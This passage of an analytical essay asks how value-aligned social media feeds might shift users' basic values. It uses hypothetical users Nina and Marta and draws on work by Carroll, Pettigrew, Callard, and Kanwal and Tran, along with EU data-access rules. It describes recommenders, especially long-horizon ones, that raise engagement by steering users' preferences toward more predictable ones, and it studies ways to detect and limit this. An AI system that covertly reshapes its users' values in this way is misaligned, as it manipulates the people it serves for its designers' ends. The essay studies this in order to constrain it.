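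Adaptive preferences are another reason for doubt. In Elster's *Sour Grapes*, a fox who can't reach the grapes decides they are sour. His wants have adjusted to his situation through a process he isn't aware of. A utilitarian who judges outcomes by whether people get what they want has to say that the fox loses nothing. If everyone's wants adjusted completely, any outcome would satisfy them, so we couldn't use satisfaction to decide what to do. Similarly, Nina may have come to find family dinners dull because her new working hours kept her from attending them.

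The best reply is that adapting can be wise. Someone who has made peace with not having children would be right to object if we told her that her contentment didn't count. Zinke argues in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)* that it sometimes seems morally right to satisfy people's preferences by changing those preferences to fit the facts, though she acknowledges limits. People can also knowingly train themselves to want less.

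This reply is weaker in Nina's case because the fox couldn't reach the grapes, whereas Nina could have kept going to the dinners, and the feed helped cause the change she adapted to. Her rating in December would be the same whether she had decided to change or had rationalised what happened.

### Her values without the feed

The perfect experiment showed that Nina would still have put family first, so a system with this target would choose the mixed feed. A real platform wouldn't know that, because neither trials nor questionnaires can show what a feed did to one person. The platform could predict Nina's values from those of similar people in a control group, but it would then be serving the average values of people like her.

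Someone also has to decide what "without the feed" means. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, which they admit is somewhat arbitrary.

Natural drift isn't always good, either. Without the feed, Nina's manager, friends and advertising would still have shaped her ideas about work. If they had convinced her that women shouldn't ask for promotion, the feed would serve that belief under this target. Some systems are also useful because, like a tutor or therapist, they change people in ways that wouldn't have happened otherwise.

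### Her values on informed reflection

Perhaps the feed should serve the values Nina would hold if she knew the relevant facts and had thought them through calmly. This would let her values develop while ruling out changes that depended on deceiving her. But nobody can put her in that position and ask what she values. The philosopher Roderick Firth's version of this idea even requires the ideal judge to be omniscient.

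There may also be no settled answer to discover. Hausman (2022), in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, objects that appeals to people's "purified" preferences conflict with the behavioural economics finding that people don't have a stable ranking of their options.

We would still have to agree on which mistakes to remove. Pettigrew imagines someone who could pay £200 a month into a pension but pays £140 because she cares much less about her life after retirement than about her life now. Her ideal self would pay more if that is irrational, but might not if it is a legitimate preference. Similarly, one adviser might blame Nina's ambition on anxiety about status, while another blames her earlier devotion to family on fear of failure, and both could say they had only corrected a bias.

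Informed reflection is more useful for correcting particular mistakes. If Nina believed that most people who start companies get rich, we wouldn't need a theory of ideal judgement to know that she should see the real figures.

### A compromise between the two Ninas

Pettigrew treats a person as a group of selves with different values, one for each time in her life. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, he says that deciding whether to adopt a child led him to this view. He argues that whoever decides now decides for the whole group, so she should use a weighted average of how her past, present and future selves would value each possible life. A nudge passes his test only if this average favours it both before and after the nudge.

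If the earlier ratings are treated as ratings of whole lives, Nina can average her two selves' ratings, giving three quarters of the weight to whichever self is choosing. In January, the life with the ambition feed scores ¾ × 2 + ¼ × 9 = 3.75. The life with the mixed feed scores 6, because both selves in it put family first. In December, the ambition life scores ¾ × 9 + ¼ × 2 = 7.25, which is more than the mixed life's 6. The ambition feed still fails, because its January average is lower than the mixed feed's. It would pass in January only if she gave her December self more than 57% of the weight.

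Averaging rules out some nudges that both selves would favour if asked. Pettigrew imagines someone who values parenthood at 128 and a childless life at 120. After adopting a child, he would value them at 12 and 8. He would favour adoption both before and after, but his life would have become much worse by his own judgement. With the same weights, adoption scores 99 before the decision and staying childless scores 120, so a nudge to adopt fails. A feed that left Nina disappointed with every possible life, but slightly less with the ambitious one, would fail for the same reason.

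The method can also favor a change because it produces strong enthusiasm. In another of Pettigrew's examples, a man values a childless life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 once he had a child. The method scores adoption at 38 and staying childless at 12, so the government may nudge him toward adopting. Yet Pettigrew introduced this case as one where the nudge seemed illegitimate. If the scale has no upper limit, a feed could pass the test by making Nina ecstatic enough in December.

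Pettigrew could reply that people may give little weight to a future self they don't recognise. If the man gave the parent only 1% of the weight, adoption would score 9.2 and the nudge would fail. But the answer then depends mostly on the weights, which many people have never set. Carroll and colleagues add that even reasonable weights could lead to inconsistent plans if people reassess them at every decision.

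### When change was the point

Nina may have asked for ambition because she wanted to become a different person. Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* describes Gina, a student deciding whether to take a music appreciation course. Gina doesn't value classical music much yet, but she has glimpsed some value in it and is dissatisfied with her own indifference.

*Proleptic Reasons* summarises Callard's argument against the view that people's reasons all follow from what they already want. Learning to value something new isn't a way of satisfying the values one already has, so if people can do it rationally, some of their reasons must come from values they don't fully hold yet. Callard calls these reasons "proleptic". On this view, calculating what January Nina would want after reflection could leave out the value she was trying to acquire.

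One reply is that Gina needs no special kind of reason, because she already partly grasps the value of music. *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (Wolfson, 2024) contrasts this idea with Callard's account. If this idea is right, Nina's values in January already included some of her December values. On either account, the feed shouldn't keep her January ranking fixed.

Neither account implies that the ambition feed served Nina well. In *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, Thomason describes the change as a gradual process in which people imagine the new life, try to learn about it and sometimes falter. Gina attends the course and does the listening. If Nina found a mentor and took on harder projects, her year looks like aspiration. If she only scrolled until family seemed less important, the feed caused most of the change, even though she had asked for it.

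### How the change came about

Nina could arrive at the same ratings in December in two different ways. She might read frank accounts of demanding careers, argue with her sister about them, try longer hours for three months and decide she prefers them. Or the feed might quietly hide her family's posts and show her former classmates' promotions until she feels left behind.

Bob's ratings would also fit someone glad to have been pushed into exercising. Carroll and colleagues conclude that if we approve of the push to exercise but not the push toward conspiracy theories, any single rule that uses only the ratings must get one of them wrong. They concede that this conclusion depends on the model leaving out morally relevant facts, but doubt that designers could ever include them all.

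*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* requires that AI systems neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) similarly argues that whether an AI should follow a change in someone's moral preferences depends on what caused the change. Later choices deserve more weight if they reflect better-formed preferences.

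The platform could start by telling Nina, before she uses the slider, that it may affect what she cares about as well as what she sees. But judging by the experiment on phone habits, a warning may protect her very little.

Consent is harder to obtain. In January Nina agreed to see different posts, but nobody asked whether she would accept caring less about her parents. If the platform asks in December, she will say yes because her values will already have changed. It could instead ask every month, show her what she said before, and let her use the old feed for a few weeks before she answers. That would at least give her a chance to object before the change was complete.

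It also matters whether the feed gives her reasons she can assess. If an article argues that a career gives people independence, she can check that claim and reject it. Two hundred photographs of award ceremonies could activate the value of achievement every day without giving her any claim to assess.

Critics could object that this standard is too strict. Most people acquire their values from parents, friends and workplaces without disclosure or much argument, and we don't call all of that illegitimate. One answer is that Nina can see what a friend wants and argue back, but she can't see how the feed chose her posts, and the company may profit from the change in her values.

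Kanwal and Tran object to ParetoUD because a system that does nothing always satisfies it, and they propose limits on how a system may influence people. One limit caps the total conflict over time among a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another caps how dissatisfied she would be with the whole period, judged by the preferences she has at its end.

Nina's year could satisfy both. In the spring she works late but still believes that family comes first, so the conflict is high. Once she puts achievement first, the conflict disappears, so a feed that changed her values faster would produce less total conflict. In December she is glad, so there is no dissatisfaction to count. Their proposal would have to rely on its separate protections against manipulation to prevent this.

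### Standards for the feed's role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects the search for the right set of preferences. It argues that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and that some values have no common scale. Nina may have no common measure for comparing a promotion with her mother's birthday. Theories of rational choice also don't determine which preferences are acceptable. Since preferences change and depend on context, they can't be the target for an AI system with a broad role. The paper concludes that such a system should follow standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should help agree on them.

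A feed could follow rules similar to a librarian's without knowing which of Nina's values are her real ones. A librarian finds Nina the business books she asks for without deciding whether she ought to care more about work, and doesn't hide the novels about families.

One objection is that this only moves the dispute to what a good feed would do. People disagree about that too, their standards also change, and the platform is itself a party to the dispute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that values conflict, but argue that people can agree on rules for a particular system without agreeing on what matters most in life. This seems plausible for a rule against secretly hiding family posts, but less so for a rule about how much ambition is too much.

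### When the designers choose the values

Pettigrew distinguishes means paternalists, who help people achieve the ends they already have, from ends paternalists, who steer people toward ends that somebody else considers better. A platform that ranks Nina's feed by her own values can justify doing so by her ends, at least until the feed changes them. It needs another justification if it promotes compassion to everyone, including people who didn't ask for it.

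One possible defence is that posts affect other people. If hostile posts lead readers to abuse strangers, a platform can demote them for the strangers' sake. This isn't paternalism, because the aim isn't to improve the reader's own life. This defence justifies reducing harm but not, by itself, trying to change what readers value. The bridging and news rankers in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge slightly reduced hostility between parties, which is a change in attitudes. Trying to make caring more important to people throughout their lives would be more intrusive and harder to defend.

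Every way of ordering a feed favours some values, so engagement ranking needs a defence just as prosocial ranking does. Supporters of prosocial ranking also argue that, since a platform can't be neutral, it might as well favour good values. But the fact that some influence is unavoidable doesn't make all influence acceptable. For example, teachers can't avoid influencing their pupils, but we still don't let them recruit for a political party.

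The line between the two kinds of ranking is not sharp. Designers decide which values get a slider, and some users had no particular values in mind until they saw the list. Pettigrew notes that some means paternalists would help people only with ends they are already committed to, and these users may have none. A user's choice also can't justify harm to others. Nina's parents never agreed to see less of her, and another user might choose to see more posts that mock his neighbours.

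Letting Nina return to the usual feed whenever she likes strengthens the case for ranking by her own values, even though by December she may not want to return. An opt-out could undermine a feed meant to reduce hostility, because the most hostile users may be the first to use it. A platform that removes the opt-out for that reason can no longer say its users consented, and would have to publish its aim and justify it to people who don't share it.

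## Ways to limit how far a system shifts its users

A platform can limit how far its feed moves people's values even if nobody agrees on which values it should serve. It could predict the shift before launch and train the feed to avoid it, restrict how the feed uses people's answers, or keep some users on a different feed and compare the two groups. Most research on these methods concerns preferences among items, and nobody appears to have tested them on basic values.

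### Predicting a shift before launch

In 2022, Carroll and colleagues proposed that platforms estimate how a new recommender would change its users' preferences before deploying it. Their five-step method represents each user's preferences and each item as a list of numbers, then combines the two lists to calculate the item's value to that user, just as the value sliders combine weights and labels.

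1. Collect records of what past recommenders showed people and what those people chose.
2. Train a neural network to estimate a person's next preferences from her record. Nobody can observe preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its predicted choices match the real ones.
3. Try the new recommender on simulated users. It shows a list, the model picks an item, the choice goes into the record, and the cycle repeats.
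4. Compare the resulting preferences with a "safe shift", meaning a change the designers trust not to be a problem.
5. Penalize the distance from the safe shift while training the new recommender.

Under the assumed rule, the chance of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value. In the simplest case, if one post is worth 2 to Marta and another is worth 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to open the first as the second.

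The distance in the fourth step is a sum over the items a user chooses:

distance = sum of (value under her new preferences − value under the safe shift)

Suppose the new feed leads Marta to open a post about a promotion. By then the post is worth 6 to her, but it would have been worth only 2 if her preferences had followed the safe shift, so it adds 4 to the distance.

Carroll and colleagues treat two kinds of preference shift as safe. The first is no change from the user's starting preferences, which they call "very crude" because people also change without a recommender. The second is natural drift, ideally defined as how a user's preferences would develop if she could see and absorb everything available, without anyone selecting it for her. Since nobody can do that, they approximate natural drift with a recommender that shows random items.

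The training objective combines both:

score = value to her now + ν₁ × value under starting preferences + ν₂ × value under random-feed preferences

The two ν's set how much each safe shift counts. Both were 1 in the experiments, which is equivalent to maximizing engagement minus a third of each distance.

This distance misses some changes in users' values because it only covers the items a user chooses. If Marta's feed contained nothing about tradition, she could stop caring about tradition without increasing the distance.

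### What happened in the simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who gradually adopted preferences they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with certain preferences also chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving them toward those preferences. The table gives the average totals over ten steps.

| Recommender | Engagement | Same items, starting preferences | Same items, random-feed preferences | Total as reported |
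|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans one step ahead, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans far ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans one step ahead, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Plans far ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned far ahead without a penalty got the most engagement, but the items its users chose had slightly negative value when judged by their starting preferences. With the penalty, the items suited both the starting preferences and the random-feed preferences much better. The penalized recommender got 30% less engagement than the same recommender without the penalty, a loss that Carroll and colleagues call slight but a company probably would not. It got about 8% less than the unpenalized recommender that planned only one step ahead.

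Those recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, whose true preferences the researchers knew. A real platform would have to train and evaluate its recommender using the learned model. When the researchers did this, the penalized recommender had a true total of 15.52, and the model estimated 15.15. The unpenalized one had a true total of 3.36, but the model estimated 7.17. The model ranked the two correctly, but its estimate for the unpenalized recommender was more than twice the true total. A platform that approved any recommender with an estimated total above 5 would have approved this one, even though its true total was below that threshold.

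### What real platforms lack

The hardest assumption to specify is how users' preferences lead to their choices. If Marta opens fewer posts about caring, she may value caring less, she may be busy, or the posts may have become repetitive. Carroll and colleagues argue that without some such assumption, inferring preferences and how they change seems too difficult.

In one simulation, a somewhat wrong rule for how preferences lead to choices did little damage, and it made the model worse at predicting choices. A platform can observe choices, so it could treat poor predictions as a warning sign. But two rules might predict choices equally well and imply different preferences, and no amount of click data would then show which was right.

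The records also need to come from many different recommenders, because the model has to predict how people would respond to one they have never used. Earlier recommenders may already have shifted the preferences of long-time users. Carroll and colleagues suggest training a second model to estimate a user's preferences when she joined from her later choices. The platform could then simulate how her preferences would have changed if she had seen a different feed from the start.

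Even a perfect version would not measure basic values. The researchers acknowledge that their "preferences" are whatever drives a person's choices at a given moment, which doesn't capture long-term preferences well. A platform could give some users a values questionnaire and train the model to predict their answers. But a click is weak evidence of a lasting goal, so the predictions might be too rough to detect a shift of a few hundredths of a standard deviation.

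### Simpler limits, applied to Marta

Suppose Marta set her caring slider to 0.5 in January and wants to raise it to 0.75 in June. The change may have come from her feed or from a spring spent looking after her father. The platform can't tell which, but it can respond in several ways.

| Design | Marta's feed in June | What it helps prevent | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep her first weights | Caring stays at 0.5 | A shift that strengthens itself | Ignores a real change of mind |
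| Ask again at intervals | Caring rises to 0.75 | Serving values she has left behind | Can amplify a shift the feed caused |
| Show her the change | She sees both settings, then decides | Changes she hasn't noticed | Her judgement may have shifted too |
| Limit each value's influence | Caring rises, up to a ceiling | One value crowding out the rest | Restricts people with strong commitments |
| Plan only a short way ahead | Caring rises to 0.75 | Slow strategies for changing her | Hides slow harms from the system |
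| Keep a randomized holdout group | Caring rises to 0.75 | Nothing directly, but it reveals average shifts | Some users don't get the new feed |

In the toy model of drift, the user's concern for caring still rises if the platform keeps her first weights, though less than if it keeps asking about her values. Her concern eventually settles at the same level whether the platform asks yearly or monthly, but it gets there more slowly with yearly questions. With a monthly pull of 0.1, it would rise from 0.5 to 0.73 after two years with fixed weights, 0.79 with yearly questions and 0.85 with monthly ones. Asking less often gives more time to notice a problem but doesn't remove the feedback loop.

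Jahanbakhsh and colleagues favour letting users revisit their settings when they choose, and suggest a button for marking a post that "aligns with my values". The button would take little effort to use, but the feed might also have influenced which posts users mark.

A platform can easily show users how their slider settings have changed, because it has an exact record of them. Showing changes in a user's questionnaire scores would often be misleading, because one person's scores are so noisy. A message telling a user that she cares much more about others than she did in January could be false, and she might start to believe it. Showing her how many posts about caring she saw each month would be safer.

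Limiting a slider's weight has no effect if caring is the only slider Marta has moved. A limit on what appears in the feed avoids this problem. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues propose letting users change how common a value is only within a certain percentile range of the whole population's feeds. For example, Marta might be allowed at most as many posts about caring as the user at the 90th percentile. But if everyone's feed gradually filled with posts about caring, the ceiling would rise too, so this design can't stop a whole population from drifting together.

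Kanwal and Tran propose limiting the shift directly. At each point in time, they compare the preferences expected under the feed with those expected under a chosen baseline. They set one limit on the gap at any moment and another on the sum of the gaps over time. If the feed kept Marta 0.1 points above the baseline for six months, the monthly gaps would add up to 0.6 points, which would count toward the second limit. The first limit is meant to control the speed of change, but as written it only controls the size of the gap, so a feed could create the largest gap allowed in the first month. The platform would still need a way to measure the gap.

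Shortening the planning horizon matters only for systems that learn from results, which the browser extension for X does not do. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues distinguished three effects of a short horizon. It rules out strategies that take many steps, it can remove the incentive for slow ones, and it hides later harms from the system, such as the trust lost through clickbait. The third effect is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. The experiments with population-based training showed that it can also be hard to tell whether a system is short-sighted.

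The holdout group is the only one of these designs that measures the induced shift. The platform would randomly keep some users on a comparison feed, let them set the same sliders but ignore their settings, and survey both groups every year. Suppose concern for caring rises by 0.12 SD among people who set that slider to 0.5 and get the new feed, and by 0.09 SD among holdout users who chose the same setting. The feed then accounts for 0.03 SD, and most of the rise would have happened anyway. That would be a good reason to accept Marta's new setting, although her case could differ from the average.

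A large platform would need only a tiny fraction of its users in the holdout and comparison groups to detect a small shift in values. It would have to keep adding new users to these groups, since long-standing members become less and less typical. It should also decide in advance how large a shift would make it change the feed, because measuring a shift doesn't limit it. Comparing the groups would still miss effects that reach everyone through other people's posts.

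For most platforms, I think the best start would be a holdout group combined with a limit on each value's share of the feed. Neither requires the platform to infer anyone's values from clicks, and Marta could still change her mind.

### No feed has zero influence

Critics can object that all of these limits depend on a baseline that doesn't exist. Even a random feed exposes users to things they would never have looked for, and if every option influences people, "no influence" can't be the standard.

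Kanwal and Tran call preventing all influence "an implausible goal". Their limits only require comparing a system's influence with that of a specified alternative, which can vary with the system's purpose. For an educational system, they suggest a human tutor. Measuring whether value-aligned recommendation changes users' values also involves a comparison, between two specified feeds.

The reply is sound, but it gives whoever chooses the baseline a lot of power over the verdict. In the earlier example of Marta's concern for security, a rule that allowed a shift of up to 0.1 would pass the value-aligned feed when compared with the chronological feed, but fail it when compared with the engagement feed or no social media. A company could choose the baseline after seeing the results. Naming it before the trial would prevent this, and reporting results for two or three baselines would show how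 much the verdict depends on the choice.

A harder version of the objection is that the baseline may be bad. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparison with no intervention is inadequate when people's existing path involves addiction, discrimination or violence. A feed that helped someone lose interest in gambling would use up its influence budget on a beneficial change. Measures of distance can't distinguish good changes from bad ones, so people would have to judge which changes to exempt.

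Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper concludes that designers should be more careful about influence in settings where it is especially hard to say what doing nothing would mean. Kanwal and Tran similarly want requirements to grow with a system's influence. A feed that people use for an hour every day would therefore need stronger evidence than a shop's list of suggested lamps.

### What platforms and European law allow

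Users already have some control over their feeds. Besides Bluesky's choice of feeds, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite Mastodon, where people can join servers with different rules, and "show me more of this" buttons on other platforms. These controls mostly let users express preferences about posts, and none measures whether a user's basic values have changed.

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms to offer at least one recommender option that doesn't use profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to assess things like someone's interests. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), which Europe's data protection authorities adopted in September, platforms should present the options equally and not nudge people toward the one with profiling. Platforms should also stop collecting data to profile people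 while they use the option without it.

Because European users can choose a feed without profiling, researchers could run a long study without the platform's help. They could pay users and randomly assign them to one of two feeds, as Gauthier and colleagues did on X, with some choosing the feed without profiling for six months and others keeping their usual one. If participants could use the option in the phone app, the trial would also avoid the main weakness of browser extensions. But a platform would find it hard to use Carroll and colleagues' method on people who had chosen the feed without profiling, because inferring their preferences from their clicks looks like profiling.

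The law does not require platforms to offer a feed ranked by users' values, so this trial could only test the effect of profiling.

The DSA also gives researchers access to data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, as the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) explain. Researchers who meet certain conditions can get publicly visible data directly from the company. Since 29 October 2025, they have also been able to apply to national regulators for "vetted" status and access to data that isn't public. Regulators normally have 80 working days to send the company a request or explain why they won't. *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, adds that applicants must first consider whether public data would be enough.

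Vetted research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU or what companies do to reduce them. The listed risks include harm to elections, minors, fundamental rights and people's physical and mental well-being, but not changes in basic values. Researchers studying value change would have to connect their study to one of the listed risks, for example by asking whether a feed that makes teenagers value achievement more also harms their mental health.

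The larger obstacle is that access to data doesn't include permission to run an experiment. The rules described in the FAQs cover data a company holds, and the company can ask for a request to be changed if the data doesn't exist. Few platforms are likely to have users' scores on Schwartz's questionnaire. Researchers could survey consenting users and ask the platform for records of what those people saw. They might also request results from a holdout group that the company already runs. Commercial interests would not automatically entitle the company to refuse, although they might lead to stricter security conditions. But regulators publish an overview of each request, so the company and everyone else would know what the researchers were looking for.

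The EU's system for giving vetted researchers access to platform data was still getting started in 2026. *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (European Commission, 2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May and were still assessing them. Most asked for social media data, on subjects such as illegal content, advertising and AI features. The Commission had also fined X in connection with its enforcement of access to public data. In September, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research* (Bruns, 2026) summarised a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS and described the access rules as helpful but "not a perfect solution".

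The EU's Digital Services Act is covering more services. Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act* reports that these three have until the end of December 2026 to meet the additional obligations. Researchers in Britain have less access to data. Gardener (2026) reports in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* that an expert group there concluded they still face significant barriers to getting the data they need.

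European researchers running a months-long trial of a value-aligned feed would need a browser extension, an open network such as Bluesky, or a platform willing to change its ranking.
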